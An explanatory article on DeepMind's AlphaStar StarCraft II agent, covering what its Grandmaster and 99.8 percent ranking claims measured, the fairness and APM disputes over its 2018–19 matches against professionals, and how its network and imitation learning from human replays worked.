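# AlphaStar's Grandmaster result in StarCraft II: what the 99.8 percent ranking measured and how it was reached

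## What is StarCraft II, and what exactly did DeepMind claim?

DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, built the computer program AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy video game with a long-running professional scene. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of the game's official online ranking, and stood above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. No earlier program had come close to the best humans at the game, even with simplified rules or superhuman speed. AlphaStar consists of three neural networks, one for each of the three sides a player can choose.

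### The game

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft II in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998). The game has team, cooperative and single-player modes, but competitive matches are usually one against one, the only format AlphaStar plays. Each player picks one of three races: the human Terran, the insect-like Zerg or the technologically advanced Protoss. Each race has its own units and buildings, and a player's strategy depends on both their own race and their opponent's. Most professionals specialise in one race.

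Both players start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, new technology and an army. Resources spent on one of these can't be spent on the others, so every opening involves some risk. A player who spends everything on workers and extra bases, for example, will be rich later but is nearly defenceless until then. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro".

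A player sees only the areas around their own units and buildings. The rest of the map is hidden by what gamers call the fog of war. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to look, which is called scouting. The screen also shows only part of the map in detail, next to a small overview map, so a player has to keep moving the camera between bases and battles.

Both players give orders at the same time throughout the game, which advances 22.4 steps a second at its fast setting. A player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) say in *StarCraft II* that games usually last from a few minutes to an hour. The games in the *Nature* paper lasted about ten minutes.

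### Why it is hard for a machine

In StarCraft II, unlike in chess and Go, where both sides see the whole board, a player can't see most of what the opponent is doing. The player has to act on guesses and remember what a scout saw two minutes ago.

Vinyals and colleagues also estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible orders at each step. In AlphaStar's format, an order specifies one of several hundred types of action (such as moving or building a worker), the units that should carry it out, a target, and when the program will next look at the game. Most of the total comes from the choice of units, because an order can go to any subset of the player's units. With 50 units, there are 2⁵⁰ possible selections, or about 10¹⁵.

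The 10²⁶ figure depends heavily on how actions are formatted, though. Two years earlier, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues had counted only about 10⁸ possible actions in the same game, for programs that had to point and click roughly as a person does. Many of the 10²⁶ orders also have the same or nearly the same effect. With so many options, a program will not find sound play by trying things at random, but the number is nearly useless for measuring how much harder StarCraft II is than Go.

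The result of a player's decisions also comes late. A player gives thousands of orders before the game ends in a single win or loss, and that result does not show which orders were responsible. A building chosen in the second minute may start to matter only when the armies meet in the eighth. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Finally, strategies beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early all-out attack tends to beat a player who has spent everything on growth, a cautious defence tends to beat the early attack, and growth tends to beat the cautious defence. No single strategy is best, and a program that learns to beat its latest opponent may forget how to beat an older one.

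In 2017, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained several learning programs from scratch against the easiest of the game's built-in computer opponents. None of them learned to win a single game. The most successful program avoided defeat by flying its Terran buildings out of reach until the 30-minute limit, when the experimenters declared a draw.

### The ladder, MMR, replays and APM

Blizzard runs the game's online service, Battle.net. Its official ranked one-on-one matchmaking is known as the ladder. After five placement matches a new player enters one of seven ladder divisions: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master or Grandmaster. Blizzard's own word for these tiers is "leagues", which invites confusion, because DeepMind gave the same name to the pool of programs in which AlphaStar trained. (Blizzard also has "divisions", groups of at most 100 players within a tier, but they have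 no bearing on AlphaStar.)

According to Blizzard's *Leagues and Ladders FAQ*, the ranking system considers only who won and how strong the players were, not speed of play or units destroyed. A player's place on the ladder is therefore evidence that they win, but not of how they do it. This matters for AlphaStar because much of the later argument was about how it won.

The divisions are based on a number called the Match Making Rating, or MMR, which works much like the Elo rating in chess. A win raises a player's rating and a loss lowers it, by more when the result is a surprise. The gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. Players with equal ratings should each win half of their games against each other, and a wider gap makes the favourite more likely to win. Vinyals and colleagues equated a rating above 3,500 with the top 22 percent of players. Dario "TLO" Wünsch,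 a professional who advised DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, had a rating of a little over 6,300. Because MMR ranks everyone on a single scale, it cannot represent the circles described above, in which a weaker player has the one style that a stronger player cannot handle.

Unlike the other ladder divisions, Grandmaster has a fixed number of places. Nethaera's *Grandmaster League Preview and FAQ*, on Blizzard's site, introduced it as a tier for the top 200 players in each region. Blizzard's *Patch 3.4*, a later overhaul of the ladder, ranks Grandmasters purely by MMR and requires them to play at least ten games every three weeks. Under its rules, the bottom five percent, ten people when the tier is full, drop out every day at 5 p.m., and contenders from below move up at 8. The rating needed to be a Grandmaster therefore depends on who else is playing.

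A replay is a recording of a finished game. Professionals review the replays of all their games, including their wins, because the fog of war hid most of the opponent's play at the time. Replays also give researchers examples of human play, and Blizzard has released hundreds of thousands of anonymised ladder replays.

Actions per minute (APM) is the game's measure of how fast a player gives commands. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues wrote that humans usually range from 30 to 300 APM, roughly increasing with skill, and that professionals often spike above 500. The average in their collection of ladder replays was 153.

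### The vocabulary of learning programs

In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it. It chooses actions using its policy, a function that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. Researchers write this as π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. For AlphaStar, s is everything the agent has observed and done since the start of the game.

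AlphaStar's policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar 139 million weights, of which it needs 55 million while playing. Training repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts in whatever direction improves the output.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. AlphaStar's basic reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game.

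Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, also became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

### The claim

DeepMind worded its claim in two ways. In the abstract of the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that AlphaStar was rated at Grandmaster level for each race and "above 99.8% of officially ranked human players". In its blog post, DeepMind wrote that AlphaStar "was ranked above 99.8% of active players on Battle.net".

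Both phrases refer to the roughly 90,000 people who had played enough on the European ladder in the preceding months to hold a place in one of its divisions. "Active players" is the looser phrase, and a reader could easily take it to include people who play only the story campaign or the cooperative missions, but the count excludes them. Ranked players have chosen to compete, so placing above 99.8 percent of them is harder than placing above 99.8 percent of everyone who plays the game.

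DeepMind's claim has two parts, Grandmaster level and the percentile. "Grandmaster level" means that the agents' ratings fell within the range that Grandmasters hold. An actual Grandmaster place on the ladder also requires regular play over weeks. The final version of AlphaStar played 90 rated games, 30 with each race.

The percentile compares AlphaStar with the whole ladder, from Bronze upwards. It is nearly the same achievement as reaching Grandmaster, which has 200 places among 90,000 players, or the top 0.22 percent. Anyone at the lower edge of Grandmaster is already above roughly 99.8 percent of the ladder, so neither the rank nor the percentile is independent evidence for the other.

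The 99.8 percent figure also covers three agents of unequal strength. Vinyals and colleagues placed the Protoss agent above 99.93 percent of players, the Terran agent above 99.86 percent and the Zerg agent above 99.76 percent, which reaches 99.8 only when rounded.

At least one news outlet got the number wrong. Vice's *DeepMind's 'Starcraft II' AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players* has an extra 9 in both its headline and its first sentence. On a ladder of 90,000 people, 99.8 percent leaves about 180 players above AlphaStar, while 99.98 percent would leave 18. Even the Protoss agent did not rate that high.

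Vinyals and colleagues also claimed that AlphaStar was the first agent to reach the top tier of human players in a widespread professional esport "without simplification of the game". The qualification matters because OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, had already beaten a professional team and 99.4 percent of online players. Vinyals and colleagues noted that it did so with some rules simplified and with only a subset of the game's characters.

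### Timeline

- **2017.** DeepMind and Blizzard release a research environment for StarCraft II, a set of tools through which programs can play the game, together with a large collection of human replays.
- **December 2018.** An early AlphaStar, under looser restrictions than the later one, wins private matches against two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier blog post with the same main title, dates the match against MaNa to 19 December.
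- **24 January 2019.** DeepMind makes the victories public. On the same day MaNa wins a live game against a version with a more restricted view of the map, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records.
- **10 July 2019.** The two companies announce a trial on the European ladder. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* sets out the terms: AlphaStar will play anonymously, only against people who have opted in, and will not learn from these games.
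- **30 August 2019.** *Nature* receives the manuscript, just over seven weeks after that announcement.
- **30 October 2019.** *Nature* publishes the paper online, and DeepMind posts its own account the same day.

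## Why were the first victories over professionals disputed?

TLO played his five private games against AlphaStar on 12 December 2018, and MaNa played his a week later. When DeepMind published the two 5–0 results in January, most observers were impressed, but many thought the matches had been unfair. In their view, AlphaStar won mainly because it could see more of the map than a person can and control its units faster and more precisely, not because it made better decisions.

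### The ten wins and the loss

Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, Catalyst. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar for only one race to save training time and make its internal results less variable. This suited MaNa, a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO is a Zerg professional who played Protoss at Grandmaster level. Beating him 5–0 was still far beyond any earlier program, but he was not at his full professional strength, so the result against MaNa is better evidence of AlphaStar's ability.

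AlphaStar played all ten games through the raw interface, which listed every visible unit on the map and its properties. The fog of war still applied, but AlphaStar never had to move a camera or click on a unit to check its health. It gave orders by naming units and coordinates, so it couldn't miss with the mouse or press the wrong key.

The two players also met a different agent in every game, so they could not use one game to prepare for the next. Some viewers thought MaNa had simply played badly. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that TLO disagreed on Twitter, where he wrote that it was very difficult for MaNa to face an unfamiliar opponent that played completely differently from a human.

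For the live game on 24 January, DeepMind used a new prototype with the camera interface. This agent received details only of what was on its screen, and it had to use actions to move the view. It was ahead after the early skirmishes. MaNa then loaded two Immortals, heavily armoured ground units, into a flying transport called a Warp Prism. He dropped them in AlphaStar's base and picked them up again whenever defenders arrived. Each time, AlphaStar brought most of its army home, and it never built the aircraft that could have shot the transport down. MaNa used the time to build a larger force of Immortals and won the game with it.

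### How DeepMind trained and chose the agents

The early AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from ladder replays. The resulting agent won 95 percent of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which DeepMind put at around the level of a Gold player. Copies of the agent then entered a training league, where they learned by playing one another. DeepMind kept adding new agents by copying existing ones, and it froze the originals so that the new agents also had to beat older strategies. The agents' goals differed, so one might train to beat a single rival while another had to beat a range of rivals and build more of a particular unit.

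The league ran for 14 days. The most experienced agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II, or about ten million ten-minute games. The agents that played MaNa had trained for a week longer than the ones that beat TLO. By AI Impacts' count, they had won 94 percent of their training games against those earlier agents.

DeepMind chose the professionals' opponents from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that the rest of the league could exploit least. (In rock-paper-scissors, this would mean playing each move one third of the time.) It did not use any agent twice, so no agent had to win more than one game. The AlphaStar that won 10–0 was a group of agents with different strategies, which DeepMind had selected because they compensated for one another's weaknesses.

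### What DeepMind said about speed

DeepMind presented AlphaStar as slower than its opponents, reporting average speeds of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also reported that AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act after an observation. From these figures and the camera prototype's high internal rating, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than click rate, reaction time or the raw interface.

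On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to its APM chart, explaining that TLO's number was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and certain key bindings, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were "sometimes higher than both players". This weakened the earlier conclusion, because a short burst at the right moment can decide a battle and with it the game.

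AlphaStar had a speed limit, which the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) gives as at most 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. This allowed 50 actions in five seconds, most of which AlphaStar could take within a single second. The limit also counted agent actions, DeepMind's own unit, and the game's counter can score each one as up to three actions. Viewers could therefore see 900 or even 1,500 APM on screen without AlphaStar breaking its limit.

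### What the critics objected to

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between people and game-playing programs, distinguishes two kinds of fairness. Input fairness means that both sides get the same information in the same form. Output fairness means that both can act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision. People complained about AlphaStar on both counts, but mainly about its control of many units at once, which is a matter of output fairness.

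The clearest example was the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar built an army of Stalkers, which shoot from a distance and can teleport short distances with an ability called Blink. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its army into three groups, attacked from several sides and kept teleporting Stalkers in and out of the fight until it had worn the Immortals down. A human player would have had to move the camera between the groups, so both AlphaStar's view of the map and its speed helped it here.

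Irpan also describes a game in which MaNa built Dark Templar, which are cloaked. A human player sees a cloaked unit only as a faint shimmer that is easy to overlook, while AlphaStar received the unit's type and position as an entry in a list. AlphaStar began building Observers, which reveal cloaked units, as soon as the Dark Templar came into range.

Irpan attributes the anger to a broken "implicit contract". DeepMind's statements about speed were true, but viewers took them as a promise that AlphaStar would stay within human limits, and then saw it exceed them. Irpan argues that nobody would have been upset if AlphaStar had openly played at thousands of actions per minute throughout.

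Irpan still defends the result, arguing that speed alone does not win games, since other StarCraft programs use thousands of APM and are far below professional level. AlphaStar also had to judge when to attack, when to retreat and which target to shoot first. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a forum post about an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, makes the same point about earlier programs. This is a good argument that AlphaStar had learned something those programs lacked. But speed can be necessary without being sufficient, so the failures of faster programs don't show that AlphaStar would have beaten MaNa at human speed.

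Canaan and colleagues mention another defence, that DeepMind wanted techniques for real-world problems, so it was good that its agent found a strategy that made full use of its advantages. This is reasonable if the aim is a useful program, but it doesn't show whether AlphaStar understood the game better than MaNa.

### Korzekwa's replay analysis

According to the forum post, Pietikäinen found that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds at a time, while the fastest humans can't sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two. The claim about humans is wrong for raw APM, since Joona "Serral" Sotala, a leading Zerg professional, has kept up 600 for ten seconds. Comparing him with AlphaStar requires looking at what the actions were.

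Rick Korzekwa compared the players' speeds in September 2019 for AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI. His first example was the second game against MaNa. MaNa was faster both over the whole game, averaging 270 actions per minute (APM) to AlphaStar's 180, and in each player's fastest five seconds, reaching 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495. DeepMind's averages, which cover all the matches, are higher for both players, but the ratio is similar.

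MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa could only guess why, but thought he may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while moving units around dangerous spots, concentrating fire on the weakest targets, lifting enemy units off the ground with a special ability, and giving a few orders back at its base.

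Average APM is misleading for several reasons:

- Repeated keys count as separate actions. About a third of Serral's actions in his ten-second burst came from holding down a key to turn a group of larvae into soldiers. With the right computer settings, a held key can produce more than 6,000 APM.
- Empty selections count too. A player who flicks between two groups of units adds to the total without changing anything in the game. Korzekwa tried this himself against the built-in opponent. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.
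- An average over a whole game mixes quiet minutes with battles. AlphaStar did little in the quiet minutes, which kept its average low however fast it fought.
- APM does not measure precision. An exact click on one unit in a crowd counts the same as a careless click on open ground.

Korzekwa therefore compared speeds in combat. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast and found 51 replays of tournament games that included at least one of them. He discarded files that no longer opened and games that duplicated a player, pairing or map, and stopped when he had enough games, ending with 15. For each player, he took the three highest five-second peaks in speed and watched the replay to see whether the player was fighting at the time. He then added two to four more five-second stretches of combat per player.

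Outside combat, the professionals often peaked at 550 to 600 APM. In combat they mostly peaked at 200 to 350, with a few much higher values. Korzekwa found that these high values tended to include repeated clicks or orders to produce new units. He was not confident that any of the professionals had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat with useful fighting commands alone. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

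AlphaStar was much faster. Its lowest five-second peak in a win against MaNa was just under 500 APM, apparently in the second game, so Korzekwa's opening example was one of its slower performances. He found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match and was probably the main reason it won, though he thought the second point was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

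Korzekwa listed five possible sources of error:

- His choice of players and games depended on a small number of Reddit users and friends.
- He judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert on the game.
- His software seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five.
- The five-second window was somewhat arbitrary.
- The software left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he had not checked its code closely.

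The first problem probably does little harm to Korzekwa's conclusion. He looked for unusually fast players, so his sample should overstate typical human speed, and AlphaStar was still well ahead. The second is more serious, because the comparison depends on separating combat commands from everything else. Korzekwa also assumed that AlphaStar wasted no clicks, but it had learned to make some wasted clicks from human replays, so its useful speed was somewhat lower than the raw count. Still, these problems would have to be very large to close the gap between roughly 200–350 for humans and 500 for AlphaStar.

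### Why did the camera prototype lose?

Newcomb's headline reported one human win in eleven games, but AlphaStar won all ten games with the raw interface and lost the only one it played with a camera. The camera is therefore an obvious possible cause of the loss. Korzekwa noticed that the prototype using the camera was worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It had to remember what was happening off-screen, while the earlier agents could see it. This would be consistent with its repeatedly bringing its whole army home.

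DeepMind had trained two new agents for seven days each, one with the camera interface and one with the raw interface, and rated them almost equally, at more than 7,000 MMR. But these ratings came from an internal leaderboard, and an agent that does well against other agents may still lose to a tactic they never use.

The prototype may also have had too little training. It had trained for half as long as the agents that beat MaNa and about as long as those that beat TLO. The TLO agents had lost 94 percent of their games against the MaNa agents. Korzekwa took this comparison as support for the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because DeepMind trained the prototype against the existing league. The prototype therefore probably faced stronger opponents from the start than the TLO agents had, and may have been stronger than they were after a week of training.

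The remaining possibility is that the December agents had the same weakness and MaNa needed six games to find it. Agents in the league learned to defend only against what other agents did to them. If no other agent had harassed a base with a transport the way MaNa did, none would have learned the right response, however long they trained. AI Impacts thought the camera and the short training were more likely explanations but could not rule this one out, and Korzekwa saw similar lapses in the later ladder games. A rematch in which MaNa tried the same trick on a December agent would have tested this directly. One game against one prototype can't distinguish between the three explanations, and all of them may have contributed.

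### What DeepMind changed before the ladder trial

Blizzard's announcement of the trial and DeepMind's October post describe these changes:

- AlphaStar played through a camera-like view. It received information about its opponent only from inside that view and could send units only to places within it.
- DeepMind set stricter limits on the number of actions per minute and per second, including peaks, in consultation with professional players.
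- AlphaStar played as and against all three races, with one network for each in place of a selection of agents from the league.
- The training league ran fully automatically and started only from agents trained on human games, without agents from earlier experiments.
- The games took place on Battle.net, on the same maps and under the same conditions as those of human players.

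## How did the agent learn to play from human games?

Every agent in AlphaStar's training league started from a network that had learned to imitate human players. In a 2020 thesis, David Choi of DeepMind, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, describes a strategy that trial and error alone would almost never find. The Banshee is a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible and badly damage an opponent with weak air defences. To use it, a player has to scout, put up the right series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then approach, cloak and retreat at the right moments. A player who leaves out any step does worse than one who never tried the strategy, so trial and error would discourage a program from it long before the program had learned the whole sequence. Human replays contain all the steps.

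### What the network receives

AlphaStar's network turns a description of the game into an order. Suppose that a Protoss agent has three Stalkers in the field and a damaged enemy Stalker comes into range. Vinyals and colleagues list the information that the agent receives at such a moment:

- A list of up to 512 units and buildings. Each entry gives the unit's type, owner, position, health, shields and energy, along with details such as its current orders and the time until it can shoot again. The damaged Stalker is one entry in this list.
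- A map of 128 by 128 squares in several layers. One layer gives the height of the ground, for example, and others mark which squares the agent can currently see, where units can walk and where there is room to build.
- Game statistics, such as the agent's resources, its number of idle workers, its upgrades, the time and the position of the camera.

The agent receives a list of units instead of the picture that a human player sees on the screen. The fog of war and the camera still limit this list. The entry for an enemy unit outside the camera view contains only its owner, its position and whether it is currently visible or just remembered.

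### How the network combines the information

Three parts of the network, called encoders, turn the three kinds of input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until they are useful for choosing orders, without anyone assigning them a meaning in advance.

The encoder for the units is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It starts with a vector for each unit and recalculates it using the vectors of all the other units, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The network learns this weighting, called attention, during training. The enemy Stalker's vector can then reflect both its own low health and the three hostile Stalkers nearby. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scaled-down copy of AlphaStar whose transformer has three layers, each of which repeats this recalculation. According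 to *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a summary of DeepMind's detailed architecture file, the encoder ends with 256 numbers for each unit and another 256 for the list as a whole.

A convolutional network, which combines each square with its neighbours, processes the map. The map alone would give it the height of the ground under the damaged Stalker but not the Stalker's health or type. DeepMind added this information through what it calls scatter connections, which shorten each unit's vector to 32 numbers and write them onto the map at the unit's square. The network then shrinks the map in steps to 16 by 16 squares and summarises it in a single vector. It also keeps the intermediate results, which it needs later to choose an exact location.

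The third encoder processes the game statistics with a few ordinary layers. The network joins the results of all three encoders and passes them to a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers from one decision to the next. At each decision, the LSTM calculates how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. An enemy building that a scout saw two minutes ago can therefore still affect the current order.

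### How the network puts an order together

The network doesn't pick from a list of 10²⁶ complete orders. It fills in one field at a time, and each choice becomes an input for the next. In the Stalker example, the fields might be:

1. **Action type:** attack.
2. **Delay:** eight game steps, or about a third of a second, until the agent next observes the game.
3. **Queueing:** carry out the order now, without waiting for earlier orders to finish.
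4. **Selected units:** the three Stalkers.
5. **Target:** the damaged enemy Stalker. For other orders, this could be a point on the map.

There is also a minor field for issuing the same order several times. Leaving that aside, the probability of the complete order a is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

π(a | s, z) = P(type | s, z)
× P(delay | type, s, z)
× P(queueing | type, delay, s, z)
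× P(units | type, delay, queueing, s, z)
× P(target | type, delay, queueing, units, s, z)

As before, s is the situation, and z is a summary of a strategy, explained later in this section. If the five probabilities were 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability of the whole order would be their product, 0.0027. The formula is exact, since any joint probability can be split up this way. Language models split up the probability of a sentence in the same way when they produce it word by word.

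Splitting each action into separate fields means the network needs far fewer outputs. *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, a 2021 critique by Liu, who was first author on the mini-AlphaStar paper, gives the size of each field: 564 action types, 128 delays, two queueing options, 512 entities to select, and 512 entities or 256 by 256 map points to target. A network with one output for every combination would need about five trillion outputs, even if each order could go to only one unit. With separate fields it needs about 67,000, nearly all of them for map points.

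Because the number of units keeps changing, AlphaStar selects them with a pointer network, whose outputs refer to entries in the current list of units. According to Yekun, each unit has a key of 32 numbers, and the network calculates a query of the same length from the choices it has made so far. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a unit. It then updates the query and draws again, up to 64 times. P(units) in the formula is therefore itself a product, with one factor for each unit selected.

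The network blocks choices that would break the rules of the game, such as ordering a building to walk, by setting their probability to zero. Liu points out that the research software doesn't list which types of unit can perform which actions, so DeepMind must have added this information by hand. Liu rightly considers this another way of putting human knowledge into AlphaStar, though that knowledge covers only the rules, not how to play well.

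AlphaStar has 139 million weights, 84 million of which are needed only in training. Most of these presumably belong to the value functions, which estimate the expected result. The 55 million weights used in play were few enough for Vinyals and colleagues to run each agent on a single consumer graphics card during the ladder games.

### Learning to predict a player's next order

For the imitation stage, Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 ladder replays by players rated above 3,500 MMR to train one network for each race. All the games came from StarCraft II versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6.

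*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of what programs can learn from recorded games alone, used a similar collection of games that lasted about 11 minutes on average, or 15,000 game steps. At that length, AlphaStar's 971,000 games add up to about 20 years of play. Mathieu and colleagues kept only the steps at which a player gave an order, much as the original team had done, which made the games 12 times shorter and left roughly 1,250 decisions per player per game. Each order includes a delay because the network has to predict how long the player waited before acting again.

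Training works like a very long guessing exercise. The replay supplies what a player could observe at some moment, and the network calculates a probability for every option in every field. Training then compares these probabilities with what the player did. The measure of error, or loss, for one order is:

L = −log P(type) − log P(delay) − log P(queueing) − log P(units) − log P(target)

Each probability is the one the network gave to the player's actual choice. The loss is zero if the network gave every choice a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, L equals −log π(a | s, z). In the Stalker example, L is 5.9 with natural logarithms. The target contributes 2.3 of this because the network gave the correct target a probability of only 0.1. The queueing option adds only 0.1 to the loss.

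Vinyals and colleagues describe the loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When one of the distributions is a single human choice, the KL divergence reduces to the formula above. They also added a penalty for large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

During this training, the network fills in the later fields of each action using the human's action type instead of its own prediction. If it predicted a retreat but the player attacked, it still learns which units a player would choose for an attack.

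At this stage, the network was trained to match the players' orders, whether or not the orders were good. Half of the players in these games lost, and the network learned from them too.

### The statistic z

At the start of a game, every Protoss player is in nearly the same situation, but some plan an early attack and others a slow build-up. A network that receives only the current situation can learn how common each plan is, but not which one a particular player is following. When the network plays on its own, it may start one plan and drift into another.

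Vinyals and colleagues gave the network an extra input, a statistic z extracted from each replay. Its first part is the build order, which is the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed. Its second part, the cumulative statistics, records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any time in the game.

As an invented example, suppose that a Protoss player opens with a few workers (Probes) and basic buildings and later switches to Dark Templar, the cloaked units that MaNa used against the early AlphaStar. Shortened to its first ten items, z could look like this:

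| Part of z | Content |
|---|---|
| Build order | Probe, Probe, Pylon, Probe, Probe, Gateway, Probe, Assimilator, Probe, Cybernetics Core |
| Cumulative statistics: present | Probe, Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Stalker, Twilight Council, Dark Shrine, Dark Templar |
| Cumulative statistics: absent | Stargate, Void Ray, Carrier and everything else |

Once the Cybernetics Core is finished, the player can build a Twilight Council and then a Dark Shrine to get Dark Templar, or a Stargate to get aircraft such as the Void Ray. With this z, the network should learn to make the Twilight Council likely and the Stargate very unlikely. With the z of a player who built Void Rays, it should do the opposite in the same situation. The researchers can therefore use z to choose a strategy for the agent without programming any of the steps. Because z only outlines the strategy, the network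 still has to work out how to fight, when to attack and how to respond to the opponent.

In training, z also includes information about units that the player won't build for several minutes. A network that always had this information could come to depend on it, so Vinyals and colleagues set z to zero in 10 percent of cases to make the network also learn to predict orders from the situation alone. This was important for the ladder trial, where the agents played without a z and could follow any strategy.

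### Fine-tuning on the best players

After training the network on all the replays, Vinyals and colleagues trained it further on a much smaller set of 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR, a threshold only slightly below TLO's rating. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, the extra training raised the network's win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87 to 96 percent.

It may seem simpler to train only on the best players from the start, but this works badly. Mathieu and colleagues tried several selections of replays and tested the resulting agents against the strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat. They counted each player's side of a game separately:

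| Training data | Player records | Wins against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,500 MMR, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Above 6,000 MMR, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Above 6,000 MMR, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Above 3,500 MMR, then fine-tuning on wins above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

The smaller sets contained better play but too few examples for the network to handle new situations. The network can learn the basics from the full set, such as how to run a base and move an army, and then improve its choices by training on the best games. But adding more games eventually stops helping much. Mathieu and colleagues got almost the same win rate with a tenth of the full set, which suggests that AlphaStar had enough human games overall but too few by very strong players.

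Mathieu and colleagues also improved their fine-tuned agent without further training. An agent normally picks its orders at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes makes an unlikely and probably bad choice. They lowered a setting called the temperature from 1 to 0.8, which shifted the probabilities towards the likelier options and raised the agent's win rate from 90 to 95 percent. According to Yekun, the original AlphaStar also used a temperature of 0.8 for its action types.

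### Which parts of the network mattered?

Vinyals and colleagues chose the parts of the network by how well they worked in imitation. This is far simpler than testing each design in a training league, where the opponents keep changing as well. They measured the effect of four components by adding them one after another to a simpler network, training each version on human games and playing it against the Elite bot:

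| Network | Wins against the Elite bot |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| + action delays | 7% |
| + pointer network | 36% |
| + transformer | 71% |
| + scatter connections | 87% |

These effects are large, given that the versions differed only in network design. The transformer and the pointer network, which both process the list of units, brought the largest gains. But each row includes all the components above it, so the size of a gain depends partly on the order in which the components were added. Scatter connections might have added more than 16 points if they had come first, or nothing without the transformer's unit vectors to write onto the map.

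This comparison doesn't include the LSTM, and later evidence raises doubts about whether the LSTM helped. When Mathieu and colleagues trained an improved version of the network by imitation, it won 84 percent of its games against the bot without memory, but 70 percent when it had an LSTM. This surprised them, particularly because the version with the LSTM was better at predicting human orders. The reason may be that players often repeat orders, so a network with a memory can predict the next order from the previous ones without learning why the player gave them. Mathieu and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave the network the location of its previous order, which made it fit the training games too closely.

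AlphaStar would not necessarily have been better without a memory. Mathieu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, and forgetfulness may matter less against a bot than against a person. A transformer used as the memory also did better than no memory, at 89 percent, after they doubled the training. Still, the result shows that a network can predict people more accurately without playing better.

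### How good was imitation alone?

DeepMind entered the fine-tuned networks in the ladder trial as AlphaStar Supervised, and each played 30 games. They reached 3,947 MMR with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg. Their average of 3,699 placed them above 84 percent of ranked players.

AlphaStar Supervised could build every unit in the game, and its strategies varied between matches. Vinyals and colleagues valued this variety more than playing strength because they wanted a broad starting point for reinforcement learning.

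But the network was much weaker than the best players it had learned from. Its average rating was only 200 points above the minimum for the replays in the first stage, and 2,500 points below the minimum for fine-tuning. One likely reason is that small errors build up. When the network plays by itself, it eventually makes a mistake that a strong player wouldn't, which leads to a situation that is rare in strong players' games. Its predictions are less reliable there, so it makes more mistakes.

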